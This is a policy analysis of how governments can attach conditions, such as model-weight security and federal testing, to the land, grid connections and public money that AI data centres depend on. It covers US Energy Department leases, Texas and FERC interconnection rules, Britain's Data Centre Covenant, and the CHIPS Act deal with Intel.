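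The first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth are due in 2028 and the whole campus in 2032. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, but Forster found that SB Energy planned to begin construction in October. Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was still travelling around Ohio in mid-October to promote the project.

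At Paducah, another former enrichment plant, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus and the power company NextEra to supply it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, more than the campus will need, so that it can send the surplus to the regional grid. As of July, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. The department expects construction to finish in 2031.

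Savannah River is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the government chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from advanced nuclear reactors. At Oak Ridge, the department turned down, for the time being, the proposals it had received for two parcels of land. Pounds reported in late August, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department wanted to concentrate on finishing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah.

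Developers at these sites accepted conditions, or at least made promises that officials welcomed. They agreed to bring their own power and keep the cost off other customers' bills, in line with a White House pledge on electricity prices. The Department of Energy's Paducah announcement mentions no duty to protect models or let the government test them, and OpenAI's commitments at Portsmouth, as Forster describes them, concern jobs, water, power and local spending. The leases could contain security terms that nobody has announced. On the public evidence, though, the government used its land to bargain over electricity but not over security, so the exchange IFP proposed remains untested.

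The choice of developers also creates a problem for anyone who wants to revive the evaluation term, because SB Energy, Brookfield and Amentum are not frontier labs. The January order applied the term to whoever owned or operated the data centre under a federal contract. At Portsmouth that would be SB Energy, while the models will belong to OpenAI. A condition on the landlord binds the lab only if the landlord has to include it in the lease. IFP avoided this gap by proposing security duties for the users of data centres as well as their builders and operators.

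### What Anthropic asked for, and what it offered

Anthropic published its own infrastructure proposals in July 2025, the month of the revocation. It expected a single frontier training run to need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It argued that the executive branch could remove obstacles to building these data centres without new powers from Congress.

Anthropic wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land in western states, close to other federal land where developers could build solar or geothermal plants. It proposed a programmatic review of data centres, to be finished by June 2026. It also wanted the Energy Department to use existing partnership powers to approve some power lines in place of state regulators. Under its plan, utilities would connect new power plants in two or three years instead of four to six, and the president could order vital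 connections under the Defense Production Act as a last resort. Anthropic also asked for more federal lending for power lines and guaranteed loans for makers of grid equipment.

In return, Anthropic offered little that would bind it. It supported making developers pay for new power lines so that households would not, and said the building programme would create tens of thousands of jobs and keep the United States ahead in AI. It also proposed cybersecurity requirements for imported energy equipment, which would apply to other companies. The paper does not commit Anthropic to protecting model weights to a particular standard or to letting federal testers examine models trained at the new sites.

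This does not show that Anthropic would have refused such terms. A company has little reason to propose a requirement that officials are not asking for, especially if its rivals would not have to meet it. The July order set no security condition when it supplied versions of several things on Anthropic's list, including access to federal land, more categorical exclusions and a review of whether data centres needed their own nationwide wetlands permit. It is hard for the government to add conditions to a benefit it has already given.

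### How developers could escape the terms

Developers could get round even strict security terms in a federal lease, most easily by building on private land nearby, as they could at Portsmouth. SB Energy's applications to fill streams and wetlands there identify a little over 1,000 acres of private land near the federal site for data centres and power plants, and the company already holds options to buy it. Forster found it unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land, since the old enrichment plant is still being cleared of radioactive and other contamination. If they are built on the private land, a condition in the federal lease will cover them only if the department writes it to apply to the whole campus.

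Developers can also reduce their need for federal sites by generating power on their own land, but this works less well for the largest projects. Anthropic doubted that anyone could build 5 gigawatts of generation beside a single data centre by 2028, and noted that the biggest American nuclear plants produce no more than about 4.5 gigawatts. The government's influence is therefore probably greatest over the giant clusters that IFP had in mind.

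A lab might respond by dividing a cluster among several smaller private sites. IFP expected 5-gigawatt clusters to spread across more than one data centre. But splitting a cluster makes it harder to link the chips closely, and in 2025 labs still trained their largest models mainly inside single data centres. A lab could also build abroad. Gulf states have offered cheap fuel and public investment, but American companies would need export licences for the chips.

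The terms may not add much security even when developers accept them. The January order required developers to follow whatever available standards the Commerce Department identified. IFP listed seven candidates, including the Pentagon's strictest certification for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information and the government's high-security baseline for cloud services. It concluded that even together they would not protect an AI data centre from the most sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence service could still steal a model from a developer that had passed every audit, and officials might be less vigilant because the developer had passed.

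IFP proposed that the government do part of the security work itself. Intelligence officers would warn data centre operators about weaknesses, the FBI and other agencies would help screen staff, and a federal team would regularly try to break in. This would probably achieve more than a checklist, and it would give labs help they cannot buy. It would also require scarce government experts at every site.

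Weights can also be stolen away from the protected site. A lab that trains a model in Ohio will copy the weights to other data centres to serve its customers, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. The January order arguably covered those copies, because its security term applied to weights "developed" at the site. To enforce the term there, the government would have had to inspect buildings that it did not own and that might belong to a different company.

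The government also has less leverage over the developer once the buildings are up. A lease preserves more of it than a construction permit does, because the government remains the landlord and can use the lease to require inspections and impose fines. The harshest penalty is eviction, but few developers would expect an administration to shut down several gigawatts of computing over a failed security audit. The fines that the Defense Department was supposed to introduce under the January order would have been a more believable threat.

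The government would keep more influence if it leased land in stages. Amentum's lease at Savannah River is meant to be phased, and most of the Portsmouth campus will still need new power plants and lines after the first 800 megawatts open in 2028. The Energy Department could lease each new parcel only if the buildings already running have good security, which would give SB Energy and OpenAI a reason to comply until about 2032. It would have to write that condition into the first lease, which it had not signed as of late August.

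## Grid connections, electricity bills and local consent

A developer that builds on private land avoids the terms of a federal lease, but it usually still wants power from the public grid. In 2026, officials in Texas, Washington and London tried to set new conditions for connecting large sites to the grid. Voters in ten American states also decided whether to restrict data centres in their area.

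### How a large site gets connected

The developer applies to a utility and states how much power it wants, where, and by what date. It usually has to show that it owns or leases the site. Engineers then model the grid with the data centre added, looking for lines that would overload and faults that could spread. They list the upgrades needed, such as a new substation or a stronger line, and estimate the cost. The developer signs a contract to pay its share, the utility buys the equipment and builds the upgrades, and the site can switch on after final checks.

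Applicants wait in a queue because each study depends on the projects ahead. If a 500-megawatt site drops out, the results change for every project behind it, and engineers may have to redo those studies. Speculative requests make this worse, since a developer that has not chosen a location can apply in five places and later cancel four. In June 2026, Utility Dive reported that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly 90% of them from data centres. That is almost nine times what Anthropic expected AI to need nationwide by 2028, so most of these projects will probably never be built.

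Officials can set conditions at every stage of a grid connection. They can require a company to provide information and a deposit when it applies, pay before the upgrades begin, and follow operating rules for as long as the site draws power.

Arranging payment for upgrades is difficult because a company may leave before the utility has recovered its money. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines for one data centre and plans to recover the money at $20 million a year for 30 years, ignoring interest. If the company leaves after five years, $500 million is still outstanding, and the utility will try to collect it from its other customers. If the company had promised to pay for at least ten years, the shortfall would be $400 million. To avoid any shortfall, the utility needs a large exit fee or payment in advance.

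Some utilities now negotiate this protection customer by customer. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes one contract between Amazon and the utility PECO for a planned data centre in Pennsylvania, and five between Commonwealth Edison and other developers. The contracts generally include minimum payments, termination fees and financial security, which often covers the expected cost of serving the site for ten years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved all six, but Commissioner Judy Chang warned that private deals might not protect other customers well enough.

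Companies can also get power sooner by agreeing to occasional cuts. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, lets large users take interruptible service for up to seven years while utilities build the upgrades needed for a firm supply. A one-gigawatt site costs roughly $7.9 billion a year in hardware and buildings, so losing power for 1% of the year would cost about $79 million in idle time. Waiting a year for firm service would cost the full $7.9 billion if the chips were ready. Grid operators can therefore get companies to accept interruptions in return for earlier power, as long as the cuts are rare.

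### Texas asks for commitment, then softens its terms

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to separate serious projects from speculative ones. It applies to users that want 75 megawatts or more. According to Foley's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, a developer must tell the utility about its competing requests elsewhere in the state and about any large backup generators on the site. It must also pay at least $100,000 for the first study and show proof of financial commitment, which can be security per megawatt or a contribution to construction costs. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can order the site to run its backup generators or cut its demand.

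The state's Public Utility Commission had to turn the law into detailed rules. Its March 2026 draft included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and, as the law firm Foley noted, tied the recovery of capital to five years of operation. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the commission dropped the fee from the final rule in September and extended the deadlines for switching on. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) adds that developers now pay a flat $100,000 to begin a study. A site can run up to 24 months behind schedule before the utility has to report the site's unused capacity to ERCOT.

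By dropping the draft's fee, Texas gave up a condition that would have cost speculators far more than serious developers. The fee for a one-gigawatt site would have been $50 million, which is what a company loses in a little over two days if its chips are idle. That would hardly have troubled a developer that was ready to build, but a speculator reserving a gigawatt in each of five places would have paid $250 million, compared with $500,000 under the flat charge.

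Texas officials have been stricter about grid access itself. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre request in August. He warned that the state could deny grid access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities. According to Novaknown, Texas was also pausing new data centre connections when it adopted the softer rule. A refusal can hold up billions of dollars of equipment, so Abbott's threat puts far more pressure on developers than the fee did. It also shows that a state can use the connection queue to demand information that has little to do with electrical engineering.

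Officials can still regulate how a site uses power once it is running. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) covers an approval that requires the data centre to cut its demand quickly in a grid emergency. Texas has also approved rules that make large sites stay connected during brief disturbances, because suddenly losing several hundred megawatts of demand can unbalance the grid. A crypto industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost to her members at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Her group opposed the rules, so the figure may be high. If the same figure applied to a one-gigawatt data centre, complying would cost 10 to 20 times the fee that Texas dropped.

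### The federal regulator gives grid operators a deadline

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for a national rule on grid connections for electricity users of 20 megawatts or more. These users would pay for all the network upgrades they caused, and sites that could cut their demand would get more flexible treatment. FERC had traditionally declined to regulate how electricity users connect, so the rule would have greatly expanded its role.

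The commission chose a narrower course on 18 June 2026, ordering six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. The operators together serve about 200 million people, though most of Texas lies outside FERC's reach. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders did not change any operator's rules or immediately require anything of individual customers. FERC made a preliminary finding that existing rules were unfair or inadequate and gave the operators 60 days to respond, with the option to request up to 90 more. It suggested defining a large load as a site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, but allowed for regional definitions.

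FERC wanted the operators to address study procedures, the cost of upgrades, data centres built beside power plants, and new services for users willing to reduce their demand. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce their own, which he called "not ... a threat, but ... a statement of duty" (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The warning works much like the threat of a law behind a voluntary agreement, except that it puts pressure on grid operators instead of AI companies.

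People disagreed about whether the orders protected households. *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections* (Stan, 2026) reported that data centres would have to pay for their own connections. But consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had not settled who pays for upgrades to the wider network in PJM, the largest regional grid, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The two accounts are compatible because they concern different costs. A data centre can easily be charged for the line to its own gate, but thousands of other customers use the lines further away, and engineers can divide the cost of those lines in several defensible ways.

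PJM also wanted to be able to cut power to large users that did not bring enough new generation with them. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, new generation and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

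FERC told operators to respect deals companies had already negotiated. This reassures investors, but any new conditions will mostly not apply to sites that already have contracts, including some that labs will use over the next few years.

### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

Britain has gone furthest in putting its terms into a single offer, the Data Centre Covenant, which Chancellor John Healey announced in the Autumn Budget on 28 October 2026. The government promises "faster and more certain delivery" in return for responsible development (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). Ministers want 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Britain now has about 2 gigawatts, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). That figure covers data centres of every kind, so AI capacity probably needs to grow by more than 4 gigawatts.

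HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests, which the Treasury encourages every data centre to meet. A "strategic" data centre must meet them to qualify for extra help, and some of the duties apply only to strategic sites.

| Test | What the government expects of data centres generally | What it adds for strategic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Pay the energy costs they create, request only grid capacity they can credibly commit to, and support clean power | No separate duty |
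| Local communities | Meet existing planning obligations | Agree a Local Benefit Plan with substantial investment, linked to the site's size |
| Environment | Design new sites for a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, use little public water and reuse waste heat where practical | Report every year on energy, water, emissions and heat reuse |
| Jobs and suppliers | Create local jobs, fund apprenticeships and favour British suppliers | For the most important sites, contribute to British AI hardware |
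| Security | Provide dependable computing for public services and cooperate with the authorities | No separate duty |

Power Usage Effectiveness is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. At 1.3, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing needs another 300 megawatts for cooling and other overheads.

To meet the covenant's security test, operators should provide the National Health Service and other public services with secure, reliable computing, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). They should also work with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, share relevant information with the government and join exercises on keeping essential services running. The test deals mainly with whether Britain can rely on a data centre in a crisis. Cyber security advice might help to protect model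 weights, but the test does not mention them or require the lab to let anyone examine a model.

A UK government policy paper separately proposes legal security duties for data centres. Designated operators above certain size thresholds would have to take proportionate measures against security risks, whether or not they wanted a faster grid connection. These duties would also fall on the building's operator, which may have no control over how a tenant tests its models.

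### What a strategic site gets

Ministers plan to reserve grid connections for strategic sites and reallocate capacity when other projects leave the queue. They will work with the National Energy System Operator to find places that could get power before 2030 and will help other data centre developers transfer their early connection contracts to strategic sites. This costs the Treasury little, because much of the benefit comes from moving capacity between developers.

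"Exceptionally strategic" projects may also get permission to run temporary power plants on site until they are connected to the grid, but only if the other measures cannot supply them in time. On-site power is usually a developer's alternative to accepting the government's offer. Making it part of that offer would leave a company that refuses the terms with fewer ways to build in Britain.

The company can still build in another country. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a year's electricity for a gigawatt of computing costs about $0.59 billion. At four times that price, the extra cost over four years would be roughly $7 billion, about as much as an 11-month delay would cost. A company that can serve its customers from Ohio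 may turn down even a fast grid connection in Britain, though one that wants to work for the NHS or British banks may need computing in the country.

Britain already promises faster connections and lower energy bills to developers in its five AI Growth Zones, which are areas suited to sites of more than 500 megawatts. If those developers can keep the benefits without passing the five tests, they have less reason to accept the covenant.

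### What the covenant leaves undefined

The government has not yet defined a strategic data centre. It has promised further details and additional criteria that such projects will have to meet. Until it publishes these, developers cannot tell whether their projects qualify or confidently estimate the cost of meeting the conditions.

Several of the conditions are also hard to measure. The Treasury has put no figure on a "substantial" local investment or a "meaningful contribution" to British hardware. The developer of a 500-megawatt project might offer £5 million or £50 million and call either substantial. The efficiency target of 1.3 is much easier to check, but the covenant applies it to a building's design, and the finished building may perform worse.

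*Bot Mutiny* found no penalty for failing a test. A fast connection, like a construction permit, gives ministers little influence once the site is open. If a company then cuts its apprenticeships or stops sharing information, ministers are unlikely to disconnect the site, especially since the security test encourages public services to depend on it.

Local residents have limited power under these arrangements. Developers can ask the Secretary of State to decide their application instead of the local council, and English councils must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. The Local Benefit Plan gives residents some say over money but no right to refuse the building. Data centres also bring few permanent jobs. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus planned at Blyth, in Northumberland, should create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million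 spent.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

American officials first tried to protect electricity customers by relying on a promise from companies. In March 2026, AI and cloud companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to secure the power their data centres need and keep its cost off other customers' bills. OpenAI had already promised in January to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in February, so the pledge added little to what these two companies had offered.

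State commissions, not the White House, approve most household electricity prices, and utilities sign the contracts with data centres. A company can keep its promise only if those contracts assign the costs correctly, so the minimum payments and exit fees at PECO and Commonwealth Edison matter more to a household than the company's signature on the pledge. The pledge may still have influenced FERC, which, according to the Troutman Energy Report, named it among the developments it had followed before acting in June.

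In July, the White House expanded the pledge while Congress worked on bills to write similar protections into law. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) described growing concern among state regulators, consumer advocates and members of both parties. A statute could bind companies that never signed the pledge and let regulators penalize violations. It could also settle how network costs are divided, which the pledge leaves to negotiation, but legislators would have to choose between the competing methods.

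The promise also covers only money, so a company can pay its full electricity bill and still leave other customers short of power if new generation takes years to build. FERC ordered grid operators to report separately on how they would supply both new and existing users, but neither those reports nor company payments will get gas turbines delivered sooner.

### Residents vote, and OpenAI offers terms

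On 3 November 2026, residents in 10 states voted directly on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents of the data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

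One town's refusal rarely stops a company from building, because the company can go to the next county. But when dozens of towns refuse, the remaining sites may be further from gas pipelines or have weaker power lines, and the owners of good sites can ask for more. A vote on a ban is a poor way to bargain because residents can only approve or reject it. Before the vote, while the developer still hopes to avoid it, they have more influence over terms such as a quieter building or a larger community fund.

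OpenAI published new data centre commitments two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data centre construction (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). The company repeated its January promise to pay for electricity and grid upgrades. It added financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project, and said it would reduce its sites' demand when the grid is under strain.

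OpenAI also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, except to protect legitimate security information and business secrets. Before construction, it will publish its building plans, noise projections and the jobs it expects to create. A "local compact" will set out the terms for each site, and the company will provide annual updates and a local contact.

OpenAI asked lawmakers to make some of this compulsory for everyone, including payment for electricity and limits on non-disclosure agreements. A common rule would suit OpenAI because it has already promised to bear the cost, and its rivals would have to do the same. It wanted incentives, rather than a requirement, for cutting demand at peak times. Incentives would compensate the company for the computing time it loses with every cut, but a utility that can already require cuts as a condition of connection does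 not need to pay for them.

The timing suggests that public opposition influenced OpenAI, although the company was probably already preparing a policy this detailed before the vote. On the same day, Google pledged to cover the electricity and grid costs of a planned $17 billion data centre in Wyoming. Neither company faces a legal penalty for breaking its promise until that promise is written into a contract, a permit or a law.

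### Whether electricity rules should reach the models

The conditions cover similar ground on both sides of the Atlantic, but they bind with very different force.

| Arrangement | How it binds | What it covers | Model training, testing or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 and its rules | State law | Disclosure, study fees, financial commitment and emergency cuts | Nothing |
| FERC's June orders | Federal orders to grid operators | Studies, upgrade costs, flexible demand and on-site generation | Nothing |
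| Data Centre Covenant | Condition of help for strategic sites, encouragement for others | Bills, local benefits, environment, jobs and reliable public services | Nothing |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Public promise | Electricity costs | Nothing |
| OpenAI's November commitments | Public promise | Electricity costs, flexible demand and openness with residents | Nothing |
| November ballot measures | Local restrictions | Construction | Nothing reported |

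None of these conditions concerns how a company trains, tests or releases its models. Britain's security test comes closest, because the "relevant information" an operator should share with the government could include facts about its tenants' models, though the government has not said that it does.

There is a serious argument for using electricity rules to fill this gap. A large AI data centre is hard to hide from the utility that supplies it, so officials could find most of the sites they wanted to regulate without relying on companies to report them. Companies also value early power enough to accept costly terms. They need electricity constantly, so officials could keep some influence after a site opens. Cutting the supply to a one-gigawatt data centre by 10% for a week would idle about $15 million worth of equipment, which is a more believable penalty than closing the site.

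However, it is hard to tell from a site's electricity use what its computers are doing. A 200-megawatt site might train a frontier model, answer questions for an existing one or host thousands of ordinary business websites. A 50-megawatt threshold would apply to all three. A lab can also train a model at one site and release it from another, so testers would need to track the model rather than the site's power supply. The utility's customer may be a landlord with no right to inspect its tenant's work, as at the federal site in Ohio.

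Utility regulators are also poorly placed to judge AI risks because their expertise is in electrical equipment and rates. They must generally treat similar customers alike, and FERC objected when PJM proposed to distinguish between large users by whether they brought new generation, even though that difference concerned the grid. A rule that gave one lab slower service because of how it tested its models for biological-weapons risks would be much harder to defend under the same principle. Legislators could give regulators new powers, but they could avoid the problem by putting the testing duty directly into an AI law.

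A strict condition might also push more companies off the grid and onto their own gas turbines. The government would then lose its influence over them, and nearby residents would get more air pollution. Demands about models would also compete with demands about bills, because a developer will spend only so much to get a connection. Households may object if officials direct that money to safety tests instead of new power lines.

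Electricity rules are better suited to the narrower job of regulating the data centre itself. Officials could require operators of very large sites to identify the companies using them, meet physical and cyber security standards, and give approved inspectors access to the building. The operator can write any duties that fall on the tenant into the lease. A separate body with AI expertise could then use the information to decide which models to examine. Britain still has to write its criteria for strategic sites, and it could include these duties before it promises the scarce connections.

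## Grants, loans, tax breaks and public ownership

Governments have attached conditions to public money for much longer than to data centre power, but frontier labs take little public money. A tax credit for data centres would be worth more to them than any other support, yet it is among the hardest kinds for governments to bargain with.

How much control a government gets depends on the form in which it pays.

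| Form | Who checks compliance | What the government can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Grant paid in stages | The agency that awarded it, using the company's reports and audits | Instalments it has not yet paid and, after a serious breach, money it has paid |
| Loan or loan guarantee | The lending agency, under the loan contract | Money the company has not yet drawn, and assets it pledged |
| Tax credit | The tax authority | The credit, if the company did not qualify or broke a rule |
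| Time on a public computer | Whoever runs the machine | Hours the company has not yet used |
| Shares | The government, with whatever rights it negotiated as an owner | Nothing from the company, though it can sell the shares |

An official who awards grants can choose among applicants and ask each one for something different. A tax credit goes to every company that meets the legal definition, so legislators have to write its conditions in advance. A loan guarantee can give the company influence over the government, because a state that has promised to repay a lab's lenders will lose money if its actions push the lab into bankruptcy.

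### What chip makers had to promise

The most complete American precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds grants for companies that build chip factories in the United States. Under terms set out by NIST, the standards institute inside the Commerce Department, a company that misses its agreed dates for starting and finishing a factory must repay a growing share of its award, up to all of it. Commerce can make allowances for delays the company could not foresee or control. A company that knowingly shares sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations, including Chinese ones, must repay the full award.

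Recipients also accept a ten-year ban on significant expansion of chip production in China and other "countries of concern". According to eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, the ban covers the recipient's whole corporate group, so a company cannot expand through a subsidiary instead. It allows factories that make older types of chip mainly for the local market. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022) puts the cutoff for older logic chips, which do calculations, at 28 nanometres. A company that breaches the ban can lose its full award, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2023).

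These terms still apply after the building opens, unlike a construction permit. A company that took billions of dollars under the CHIPS Act could still have to repay all of it in the ninth year. Officials can also detect a breach fairly easily, because an advanced chip factory is hard to hide. Recipients generally report to the Commerce Department at least twice a year, and its inspector general can audit them.

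The conditions on share buybacks are weaker. The Act bars companies from spending CHIPS money on buybacks or dividends. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Approach to Applicant Capital Allocation Policies* (2024) explains that officials also tried to negotiate wider five-year limits, and pressed harder for large awards. Officials could still allow ordinary dividends, buybacks to offset shares issued to staff, and payouts after a company had met its investment targets.

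The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* pointed out that the legal ban on spending grant money on buybacks does little alone, because a company can use other funds. Suppose a chip maker has set aside $2 billion for a factory and then receives a $500 million grant for it. It can put the grant into the factory and spend $500 million of its own money on buybacks. A rule that only required an AI lab to spend its grant on security would have the same weakness. The rule would need to specify the protection the lab must have in place.

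### How Intel's grant became a public stake

In November 2024, Intel signed its award of up to $7.865 billion for factories and training in four states, according to its notice to investors (*Form 8-K*, 2024). Commerce would reimburse Intel in instalments as the company met milestones for construction, production and finding outside customers. Intel also had to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States by 2028 and might have to share unusually high profits from the factories.

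By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, according to GovCon Wire. The Trump administration then asked for about a tenth of the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents obtained by WIRED, including Intel's notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but the directors approved the deal two days later.

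Intel had been counting on grants that the government had awarded but mostly not yet paid. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also in a weak position because President Trump had called on him earlier that month to resign over ties to China. A lab that accepts a grant in instalments would be similarly vulnerable while it waited for the remaining payments.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the deal puts the total at $8.87 billion, made up of $5.695 billion remaining from the original award and about $3.17 billion for Secure Enclave, a separate CHIPS programme. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, some of which stay in escrow until it receives the Secure Enclave money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amended grant lists what happened to the old conditions.

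| Subject | November 2024 award | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel met milestones | $5.695 billion at once |
| High profits | Intel might have to share them, up to 75% of each project's award | No profit sharing |
| Buybacks and dividends | Wider limits on payouts | Ban only on using CHIPS money |
| Workforce | Specific policies | Only what the law requires |
| Expansion in countries of concern | Restricted | Still restricted |
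| Changes of control | Restricted, with financial and other tests for buyers | Restricted only for prohibited buyers and foreign entities of concern |

The government gave up its means of making Intel finish the factories, as Senator Elizabeth Warren said in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025). But she overstated the change when she complained that the administration was giving Intel billions of dollars with "no meaningful strings attached". The limits on expansion and foreign research survived, and Commerce can still demand repayment if Intel breaks them. The public also got something for its money, since Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects.

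Warren also called the shares an extremely risky investment, but they have made the government a large paper profit. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values them at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is about $15 billion more than the government paid. Under the old profit-sharing term, it could have received at most about $5.9 billion.

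### What the shares let the government do

The US government's stake in Intel gives it very little control over the company. The stake carries no board seat and no special right to information, according to Intel's statement in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The Commerce Department has to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, unless a proposal would break the share agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or damage the company's relationship with the government. The department has no veto over Intel's products, factories or choice of customers.

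The deal does contain one unusual condition. Commerce holds warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel's share of its own foundry business falls below 51%. The foundry is the part that makes chips, including for other companies. Trump valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $11 billion in August 2025, or roughly $25 each. At that price, selling the foundry would have let the government buy shares for about $1.3 billion less than they were worth. At the price in early November 2026, about $55, the discount would have been

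240.5 million × ($55 − $20) ≈ $8.4 billion

and Intel's other shareholders would have borne most of the cost. The penalty therefore grows with the company's success, and officials do not have to cancel a programme they depend on in order to impose it. The warrants expire in August 2030.

A government could design similar warrants for an AI lab. They might take effect if the lab released a model before federal testers had examined it, since both sides could easily tell whether that had happened. A vaguer trigger such as "inadequate security" would probably lead to years of argument in court.

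A golden share would give more direct control, because it lets its holder veto specified decisions no matter how little of the company the holder owns. Washington took one in U.S. Steel when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company (Fortune, 2025). It can use that share to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, for example. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares but cannot stop Intel from moving its headquarters.

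The legality of the Intel deal is still in dispute. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel replies that its directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The court has set a hearing for 10 December.

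### How much public money the labs use

Intel needed public money much more than the leading AI companies do. Chen's *The Big AI State* cites an estimate that Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle put about $342 billion into AI and data centres in 2025. OpenAI's Stargate, a $500 billion plan for up to 20 data centres, started without public funds. Chen, who wants the state to direct AI towards workers' interests, argues that federal support mainly makes the returns on private investment more certain, because capital is not scarce.

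The largest public help comes through the tax system. Chen estimates that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the federal government $19 billion in revenue in 2025. That equals less than 6% of the five companies' spending, and many other importers share the savings. Companies can also deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from their taxable income in the first year. A company that buys $10 billion of chips can cut that year's tax bill by up to $2.1 billion, instead of $420 million a year over five years. It pays more tax later, but keeps the cash in the meantime. Neither benefit requires a lab to protect its models or let anyone test them.

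The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that public investment would help make AI firms too big to fail. Rescuing such firms can be expensive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60% of the company and, according to OPB, lost about $10 billion when it sold its stake. But it did get majority ownership, which it would not get by guaranteeing a lab's loans.

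### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI suggested a federal loan guarantee, then retracted the idea after criticism. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said on 5 November that a federal "backstop" could help to finance AI infrastructure. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Lenders charge less when the state will repay them if the borrower cannot. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) put the company's planned infrastructure at more than $1 trillion. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2 billion a year.

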